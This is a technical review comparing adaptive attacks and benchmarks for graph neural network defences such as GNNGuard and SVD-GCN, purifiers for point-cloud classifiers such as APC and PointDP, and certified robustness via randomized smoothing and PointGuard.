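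The changes an attack needed depended on the defence. Gradient attacks worked on Jaccard-GCN without modification, because edges that the filter would delete had zero gradient and the attack ignored them. For GNNGuard, the attack had to switch off the similarity threshold while computing gradients, because otherwise the gradients would have given no information about most of the edges it could add. The final test always used the complete defence.

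SVD-GCN was harder to attack because its gradients are very unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with an estimate of how much of its weight each new edge would keep. Suppose the strong patterns preserve 90% of a change at a heavily cited paper and 10% at an obscure one. An edge between the two papers would then keep an estimated 50% of its weight, the average, while an edge between two obscure papers would keep only 10%. The attack therefore tends to connect nodes to those that already have many edges.

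The adaptive attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% when they changed 5% after training. With seven classes, random guessing would give about 14%. SVD-GCN's original evaluation also included an adaptive attack, which did much less damage even though it broke the usual rules by changing edges fractionally. An evaluation can therefore include an adaptive attack and still greatly overestimate a defence's robustness.

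Across all seven defences, adaptive attacks reduced the robustness score by 40% on average. The score is an area under the accuracy curve, so this doesn't mean accuracy fell by 40 points. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the rest did about the same. GRAND and Soft Median kept some advantage, but less than their original papers reported.

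Deleting edges was an unusually effective attack against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median. This makes sense for GNNGuard, which can weaken a false edge but can't restore a genuine one that has been deleted. The audit also found that models with higher accuracy on the clean graph tended to be more robust.

Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to produce a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and about three days for SVD-GCN. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should first make a reasonable effort to break it. They also published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but warn that passing it is not enough. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass the test without the graphs designed to attack it, and a new defence would have no such graphs in the test.

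### A benchmark that ranks GNNGuard first

Ngo and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for GNNGuard in May 2026. They ran 453,461 experiments, about 354,000 to choose settings for each model and about 99,000 to test attacks. For each model, they targeted 50 nodes that it had classified correctly, including nodes with many and few edges and nodes on which the model was confident or unsure. The attacker could change one to five edges per target.

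GNNGuard was by far the best defence on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. On average, GNNGuard misclassified 5.01% of the target nodes when the attacker changed one edge after training, and 5.92% when the attacker poisoned one edge before training. Averaged over both settings, it misclassified 17.6% of targets after five changes, compared with 40.9% for GRAND, 50.9% for Jaccard-GCN and 55.6% for RGCN.

Ngo and colleagues introduced a simple baseline that makes the strength of the attacks easier to judge. It chooses edges partly at random, using only the degrees and features of the nodes, and computes no gradients. The table gives the share of targets misclassified after one edge change. The "strongest other attack" is the most damaging of six established attacks for each model and graph.

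| Graph | GCN, simple baseline | GCN, strongest other attack | GNNGuard, simple baseline | GNNGuard, strongest other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| Citeseer | 15.2% | 34.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Pubmed | 10.9% | 35.9% | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Against a GCN, the established attacks did two to three times as much damage as the baseline, which picks edges almost at random. Against GNNGuard, the best of them did slightly more damage than the baseline on Cora, the same on Citeseer and less on Pubmed. An attack that searches for the most damaging edge should not lose to the baseline. This probably happened because the attackers chose their edges by studying a different model, and GNNGuard deleted or weakened many of those edges.

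The same pattern is even clearer for GRAND, where the baseline was the most damaging attack in 26 of 30 tests. Ngo and colleagues take such results as a reason to question how much sophisticated attacks have really progressed. The results are just as much a reason to be cautious about using those attacks to measure a defence.

### Why the two studies disagree

The benchmark and the audit differ mainly in what the attacker knows. In the benchmark, attackers have the data and labels but not the defended model, so they train a substitute, such as an ordinary GCN, and attack that. In the audit, they have full access to the model and its defence. When they attacked single nodes in the audit, they could change up to twice as many edges as the node had, and the model then misclassified nearly all the targets.

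Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on the defended models, and report that it did only marginally better than the version that used a substitute model. That is some evidence for the defences, but they did not design attacks to circumvent each defence's core mechanism, which they considered outside the study's scope. If PR-BCD runs on GNNGuard with the threshold in place, it gets no gradient for the edges that the threshold removes, so a small difference between the two versions doesn't show that GNNGuard can resist an attacker who handles the threshold properly.

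The misclassification rate also favours GNNGuard as a measure. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every edge. No attack on the edges could then change a prediction, so its misclassification rate was zero under all seven attacks. Ngo and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so the rate doesn't include any accuracy that GNNGuard lost by ignoring the edges.

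On citation networks, GNNGuard presumably keeps many edges, but the misclassification rate alone can't show how much of the effect comes from deleting false edges and how much from relying less on the graph. The same problem arose with GPRGNN, which became extremely robust to edge changes by ignoring the edges.

The benchmark is also transductive, so its evasion results are less informative about new nodes. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the audit also split the nodes of a single graph. Neither study establishes how well GNNGuard would work on large graphs. On the arXiv graph, Ngo and colleagues tested only undefended models against three attacks, because the other attacks exceeded their 120-hour limit.

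### The case for attackers with limited knowledge

Ngo and colleagues argue that their choice of attacker is more realistic because, in practice, attackers rarely know which model or defence they face, and defenders don't know which attack to expect. They call full access a strong and often unrealistic assumption. They also consider a change of one edge a realistic budget, whereas many papers emphasise larger ones.

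Most earlier studies copied Nettack's selection of 40 target nodes, which ignores how many edges a node has. In the benchmark, attacks on nodes with many edges succeeded only 5 to 28% of the time, even without a defence. Real networks often have far more edges per node than Cora, so the usual tests may exaggerate how vulnerable those networks are.

Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that real attackers are unlikely to know everything, and that this makes attacks with limited knowledge relevant to security. But they found that changes designed for one defended model often worked well against others, especially changes designed for ProGNN. An attacker who doesn't know the defence could therefore try a better substitute than an ordinary GCN. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for the model itself was still the most damaging.

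The benchmark estimates how often GNNGuard would stop attackers who use existing tools without knowing about it, and GNNGuard seems useful against them. But that estimate no longer applies once attackers learn which filter a company uses. Jaccard-GCN took half an hour to attack, which suggests that some defences would fail soon after attackers learn of them. The audit is the better guide for a defender who can't count on secrecy.

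### Rebuilding the object

Earlier purifiers for point clouds deleted points. IF-Defense, from 2021, instead uses a network to estimate the object's original surface and then gradually moves the points to fit it. *APC* reports that this takes 3.2 seconds per object, compared with 0.3 seconds for DUP-Net.

PointDP, which Jiachen Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a diffusion model, which learns to create realistic objects by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To clean an object, PointDP adds noise to its points and then runs the denoising steps. If an attacker has moved a point by 0.05 and the added noise is typically around 0.1, the movement is small compared with the noise, and the model may rebuild the point near its natural position. The noise must be large enough to mask the attack without erasing the details that distinguish one class from another.

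"PointDP" reports considerably more robustness than earlier purifiers, and its tests included adaptive attacks, which the original evaluation of DUP-Net did not. This is the right kind of evidence, but adaptive attacks on diffusion models are hard to carry out well because the attacker has to trace gradients through many denoising steps, and the random noise differs every time. RobustBench leaves out randomised image defences partly for this reason.

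### APC

*APC* (adversarial point counterattack) proposes a purifier that makes a single quick correction. A small network receives the attacked object, computes a counter-shift for each point and adds it to the point's coordinates. If an attacker has moved a coordinate from 0.50 to 0.54, the ideal counter-shift is −0.04.

To compute the counter-shifts, the network first looks at each point together with its nearest neighbours. It then uses max pooling to summarise the whole object, and combines the local and global information. The classifier stays frozen while APC learns from pairs of clean and attacked objects. Its training loss has three parts:

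$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha L_{\text{geo}} + \beta L_{\text{sem}}$$

The first part penalises wrong predictions by the classifier. The second penalises the distance from each corrected point to the nearest point in the clean object. The third penalises differences between the features that the classifier computes for the two objects. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the last two parts. Including these parts raises PointNet's average accuracy under attack only slightly, from 83.6% to 84.7%.

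APC was trained on three attacks on ModelNet40: one that keeps neighbouring points close together, one that hides movements in complicated parts of the shape and one that deletes points. A version trained on only one attack had 86.2% accuracy against that attack and 74.8% against the others. APC removes outliers, as DUP-Net does, before making its own correction.

The table shows average accuracy under eleven attacks on ModelNet40 and, after the slash, under seven attacks on ScanObjectNN, which contains real scans. Hybrid training used the same mixture of attacks as APC.

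| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% / 9.4% | 41.4% / 43.7% | 14.6% / 17.4% |
| Outlier removal | 65.8% / 69.4% | 75.1% / 79.1% | 69.6% / 77.5% |
| DUP-Net | 72.3% / 71.6% | 77.4% / 80.2% | 42.2% / 71.6% |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% / 42.2% | 82.3% / 46.0% | 81.4% / 50.6% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% / 72.9% | 78.5% / 78.5% | 77.6% / 79.3% |
| Hybrid training | 80.1% / 70.3% | 83.3% / 75.8% | 76.7% / 79.4% |
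| APC | 84.7% / 76.1% | 84.9% / 82.9% | 83.4% / 81.9% |

APC came first in every column, beating the next best defence by 1.6 to 4.1 points. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points on ModelNet40 and by almost nothing on the scans. IF-Defense did very badly on the scans, where its clean accuracy was only 43 to 53%. The scans have missing parts and noise, which probably make the surface much harder to reconstruct.

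APC was least accurate against deleted points on all three networks, scoring 75 to 79% on ModelNet40, although its training included that attack. It can move points but can't add them. The geometric part of its loss doesn't help much either. If an attacker deletes a chair's leg and leaves the other points alone, every remaining point still matches one in the clean object, so this part of the loss is zero.

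A purifier that works only on the input can also protect classifiers it has never seen. The paper tests this by training APC with one network and applying it to another without retraining. On ModelNet40, APC beat IF-Defense in four of six combinations, but by at most 0.8 points. In the other two, where APC was trained with a different network and then used to protect PointNet, accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 80.6% for IF-Defense. The claim that APC consistently does better after such a transfer is true on the scans but not on ModelNet40.

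### Whether the attacks on APC were adaptive

The paper describes its attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access, and calls this setting the upper bound of attack strength. But the attacker seems to have access only to the classifier. The experiments attack the classifier and then pass the altered object through the purifier, and the paper doesn't describe an attack on the two together.

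In these tests, DUP-Net with PointNet kept 84.8% accuracy under an attack based on the Carlini–Wagner method. Sun and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy, 84.5%, when the attack ignored the defence, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 0.0%. A test that still gives DUP-Net such a high score can't show that a newer purifier is any more secure.

The figures for adversarial training also look optimistic. Adversarially trained PointNet kept 85.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 85.9% on clean inputs. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, where PGD targeted the trained network itself, PointNet with max pooling kept only 16.1%. The attack budgets may differ, but the gap suggests that the 2026 tests reused objects designed to fool an undefended network. If so, the table compares how well each defence handles attacks meant for another model, and doesn't show that APC is more robust than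 adversarial training.

APC should be easier to test properly than PointDP. It has no random noise and no long series of denoising steps, and nearly all of its operations have gradients. An attacker could treat the choice of neighbours and the list of deleted outliers as fixed during each step, as Sun and colleagues did with DUP-Net's filter. APC processes an object in 0.002 seconds, so its forward passes would add only about 0.4 seconds to a 200-step attack.

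## Guarantees from random noise

A model's robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. DUP-Net's robust accuracy fell from 84.5% to 0.0% under a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no change within a budget alters the model's prediction. Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate for any classifier by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote. The usual noise suits images, but graphs and point clouds need different kinds.

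Results are usually given as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate for the stated budget. On Citeseer, an adversarially trained GPRGNN has 69.1% certified accuracy against three added edges, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary GCN. About half of that gap exists before an attacker changes anything, because the GCN classifies poorly under the noise.

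### The vote on noisy images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that the original classifier $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

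Suppose the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Then no alteration with a total length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the vote. The total length is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28.

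If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the votes are 90% for "truck" and 10% for "frog", $R$ is 0.64. An attacker who alters the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The shift takes the most votes from "truck" if the boundary between the two classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that case, a shift of 0.3 lowers the share for "truck" from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. No classifier that starts with 90% can lose votes faster, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network.

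Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. The method estimates it from a large sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit, so the certificate holds with a stated probability, such as 99%.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. These are the 2019 results for ImageNet:

| Certified radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
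|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

Smoothing works better if the network was trained on noisy images, and better still if it was trained on attacked ones. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), adding adversarial training to Gaussian smoothing produced state-of-the-art certified radii.

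### Why graphs need two noise rates

Gaussian noise doesn't suit edges, which are either present or absent. Random noise can instead switch each pair of nodes between connected and unconnected with some fixed probability. Most pairs in a real graph have no edge, so nearly all the switches add false ones.

Take a graph of 100 nodes and 200 edges. It has 4,950 pairs of nodes, of which 4,750 have no edge.

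| Noise | Genuine edges left | Random edges added |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 10% of all pairs | 180 | 475 |
| Delete 40% of edges, add 0.1% of missing ones | 120 | about 5 |

With equal rates, almost three-quarters of the edges in a noisy copy are false. The problem gets worse as graphs grow. On Cora-ML, flipping 1% of pairs would add about 28 random edges to each node, which has 6 real ones on average.

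*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses separate rates, $p_-$ for deleting edges and $p_+$ for adding them. Its method, sparse smoothing, works with any GNN. It can also certify robustness to changes in node features that record which words a paper contains, since most of those entries are zero too.

Using different noise rates for deletions and additions strengthened the certificates for node features, which were words. With both rates at 10%, the average node in a GCN had a certificate for about 2 deleted words or 2 added ones. With rates of 60% for deletions and 1% for additions, the averages rose to 10.0 and 3.4. Edges were harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest.

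Setting $p_+$ to zero, so that the noise only deletes edges, gave much better certificates against deletions. If an attacker has already added five false edges to the graph, a certificate for five deletions also guarantees that the model's prediction is the same as on the clean graph.

### How large a majority the certificate requires

Consider one added edge, with a 60% chance that the noise deletes an edge and a 1% chance that it adds a missing one. On the clean graph, 99% of noisy copies lack the attacker's edge. On the attacked graph, the noise deletes that edge in 60% of copies. In the worst case, every correct vote comes from copies without the edge. If the correct class has a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph, with $p$ at most 99%, its share on the attacked graph is therefore at least

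$$p \cdot \frac{p_-}{1-p_+} = p \cdot \frac{0.60}{0.99}$$

A share of 90% can fall no lower than 54.5%, which is still a majority, so the node gets a certificate. A share of 80% could fall to 48.5%, so the node gets none. A certificate requires a share above 82.5%.

Applying the same reasoning to more changes gives the second column of the table below. The other columns show certified accuracies on Citeseer that Gosch and colleagues reported in 2023, using these noise rates and 100,000 noisy copies. The adversarially trained models learned from LR-BCD attacks.

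| Change | Votes required | GCN | GPRGNN | Soft Median | GCN, adversarial | GPRGNN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | most votes | 38.3% | 56.2% | 63.5% | 35.3% | 72.3% |
| 1 deleted edge | 69.7% | 25.2% | 52.0% | 63.4% | 30.3% | 71.9% |
| 1 added edge | 82.5% | 15.6% | 50.2% | 63.0% | 26.8% | 71.1% |
| 5 deleted edges | 95.9% | 4.8% | 46.1% | 62.3% | 17.9% | 69.8% |
| 3 added edges | 99.0% | 1.7% | 44.1% | 62.0% | 12.4% | 69.1% |
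| 4 added edges | 99.9% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 61.5% | 6.1% | 67.9% |

A certificate for three added edges requires a nearly unanimous vote. An ordinary GCN almost never produces such a vote, while the adversarially trained GPRGNN does for most nodes.

### The GCN under noise alone

The ordinary GCN classifies 72.0% of nodes correctly without noise, and noise alone lowers this to 38.3%. The GCN already trails the adversarially trained GPRGNN by 34.0 points when the graph has not been attacked, and the gap grows to 67.4 points at three added edges.

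The noise is severe. The part of Citeseer used in these experiments has about 2,100 nodes, so adding 1% of missing edges gives each node about 21 random neighbours. Only one or two of its three or four genuine edges survive. Using separate rates for adding and deleting edges should prevent random edges from outnumbering genuine ones like this. Bojchevski and colleagues used the 1% rate for word features, and gave the same rate on Cora-ML as an example of noise that destroys a graph's structure. When they certified edges and features together, they added only 0.002% of missing edges.

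But such a low rate makes it very hard to certify against several added edges. When the noise rarely adds edges like the attacker's, the votes on the clean graph give little information about how the model would react to them. At rates of 0.002% for additions and 60% for deletions, certifying against two added edges would require about 99.997% of the votes. A high addition rate makes the certificate possible in principle, but only for models that can still classify nodes when most of their edges are random.

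An MLP would do well on this test because it ignores the edges and always gives the same vote. The adversarially trained GPRGNN behaves similarly. Its certified accuracy falls by only 4.4 points between no change and four added edges, so its predictions seldom depend on which edges the noise leaves in place. Results on Cora fit this explanation. GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD, which teaches it to nearly ignore a node's neighbours, has 74.8% certified accuracy against three added edges, compared with 67.5% for the version trained with LR-BCD, which uses neighbours more.

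The GCN might also have done better if it had been trained on noisy graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues trained their models this way so they could classify nodes despite the noise. Gosch and colleagues don't mention doing this for the models in the table.

### What training on attacks adds

Adversarial training could improve a certificate, even though it uses edges chosen by an attack and the certificate uses random ones. A model that has learned to give false neighbours less weight should also be less sensitive to random neighbours. It would then make the same prediction on more of the noisy copies of the graph, and a larger majority gives a larger certified budget.

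The Citeseer results are consistent with this but don't isolate it. Ordinary GPRGNN has 44.1% certified accuracy against three added edges, 42.4 points more than the GCN, and this gap comes from the choice of network. Adversarial training and self-training together add another 25.0 points. Self-training was a large source of robustness in Gosch and colleagues' attack tests, but they report no certified accuracy for it alone. Soft Median reaches 62.0% with neither kind of training.

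Adversarial training raised the GCN's certified accuracy against three added edges from 1.7% to 12.4% on Citeseer but lowered it from 12.3% to 10.6% on Cora. This further suggests that a fixed filter can learn little from attacks on edges.

In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues left adversarial training for future work because they lacked a strong enough attack on a smoothed graph classifier. They did try a related method from images, which trains the smoothed classifier directly instead of the network inside it, but it did not improve node classification. They suggested this was because one change to a graph can affect the predictions for many nodes, whereas a change to an image affects only the prediction for that image.

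### PointGuard and random subsets of points

Adding Gaussian noise to a point cloud's coordinates gives a guarantee only against attacks that move points. The guarantee requires the clean and attacked inputs to have the same number of points, so it doesn't apply when an attacker adds or deletes points.

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) replaces the noise with random sampling. It repeatedly draws a small subset of the points, usually 16, has a network such as PointNet classify each subset, and returns the class with the most votes. If an attacker has altered only a few points, most subsets contain none of them.

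For example, suppose an attacker alters 10 of an object's 1,024 points. The probability that a subset of 16 misses all of them is

$$\frac{\binom{1014}{16}}{\binom{1024}{16}} \approx 0.854$$

At most 14.6% of the votes can change. If all of them move from the correct class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 29.3 points, so any lead larger than that is safe. A vote of 70% to 20% would give a certificate, but one of 55% to 30% would not.

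Added and deleted points require smaller leads:

| Change to a cloud of 1,024 points | Lead required |
|---|---|
| Delete 10 points | 14.6 points |
| Add 10 points | 17.0 points |
| Replace 10 points | 29.3 points |

Replacing a point does the most damage because it removes a genuine point and adds a false one. PointGuard also covers attacks that mix additions, deletions and replacements. Its guarantee holds however far a point moves, because the move doesn't affect the network's vote on any subset that excludes the point. Liu and colleagues proved that no larger budget can be guaranteed without further assumptions about the network.

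A network trained on complete objects does badly with only sixteen points, which give very little information about an object. Liu and colleagues trained PointNet on random subsets instead, which substantially raised its certified accuracy. This resembles training on noisy images and involves no attacks. Smaller subsets are less likely to contain an altered point, but they lower accuracy on clean objects.

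On ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per object, PointGuard had 69.7% certified accuracy when an attacker could replace any 30 points. An undefended PointNet had 0% accuracy under an actual attack of that size. Gaussian smoothing also had 0% certified accuracy, but this was almost inevitable because a replaced point could move up to 3.46, the full distance across the space. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and 10,000 votes, even a unanimous vote would certify a total movement of only about 1.5, less than that one point could move.

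The comparison with DUP-Net is more informative. Liu and colleagues set PointGuard's certified accuracy against published results for DUP-Net under one particular deletion attack:

| Deleted points | DUP-Net under one attack | PointGuard, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 64.3% |
| 150 | 57.7% | 53.5% |

A stronger attack could lower DUP-Net's figures, but PointGuard's are a minimum for every deletion attack of that size, apart from a small chance of sampling error. *PointCert* (2023) removes that chance by providing a deterministic guarantee for point clouds.

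### Certified budgets and attack budgets

Certificates mostly cover smaller or different changes from those in the attack experiments.

| Data | Certified budget | Certified accuracy | Budget in attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Total length of 3.0 | 12% | 4 levels for every pixel value |
| Citeseer | 4 added edges | 67.9% | About 90 edge changes |
| ModelNet40, moved points | 30 points, any distance | 69.7% | Every point, up to 0.05 per coordinate |
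| ModelNet40, deleted points | 150 points | 53.5% | 200 points |

An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 3.0 evenly across them, each value changes by about 2 levels, half of what the AdvProp experiments allowed. With a radius of 0.5, each value changes by only a third of a level.

The two Citeseer budgets differ in where changes can be made as well as in size. LR-BCD's limit at each node forces it to spread its 90 changes across the test nodes. A certificate covers four added edges anywhere in the graph, even if all four are at the node in question. For a typical node with three or four edges, that is more than LR-BCD could change there directly, but LR-BCD could also make many changes around the node's neighbours. Four false edges may also be enough to change the node's most probable class, so some of these certificates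 may guarantee over-robust predictions.

Certificates can also greatly understate a model's robustness. An MLP is immune to edge changes, but with the noise rates and 100,000 votes used on Citeseer, it would be certified against at most six added edges, because a finite sample can't prove that a class would win every possible vote.

For point clouds, PointGuard gives no protection against a rotation or the standard PGD attack, which moves all the points a little, because every subset then consists of altered points. With subsets of 16 from 2,048 points, PointGuard can't certify more than 86 replaced or about 90 added points even if the vote is unanimous, and several of the attacks on point clouds added 100 or more. Gaussian smoothing suits small movements better, but a total length of 1.5 spread over 2,048 points allows only about 0.02 per coordinate, compared with PGD's 0.05.

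All these certificates concern evasion. The partitioning method in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* covers poisoning instead. It works because a poisoner who corrupts a few partitions can change only the votes of the classifiers trained on them.
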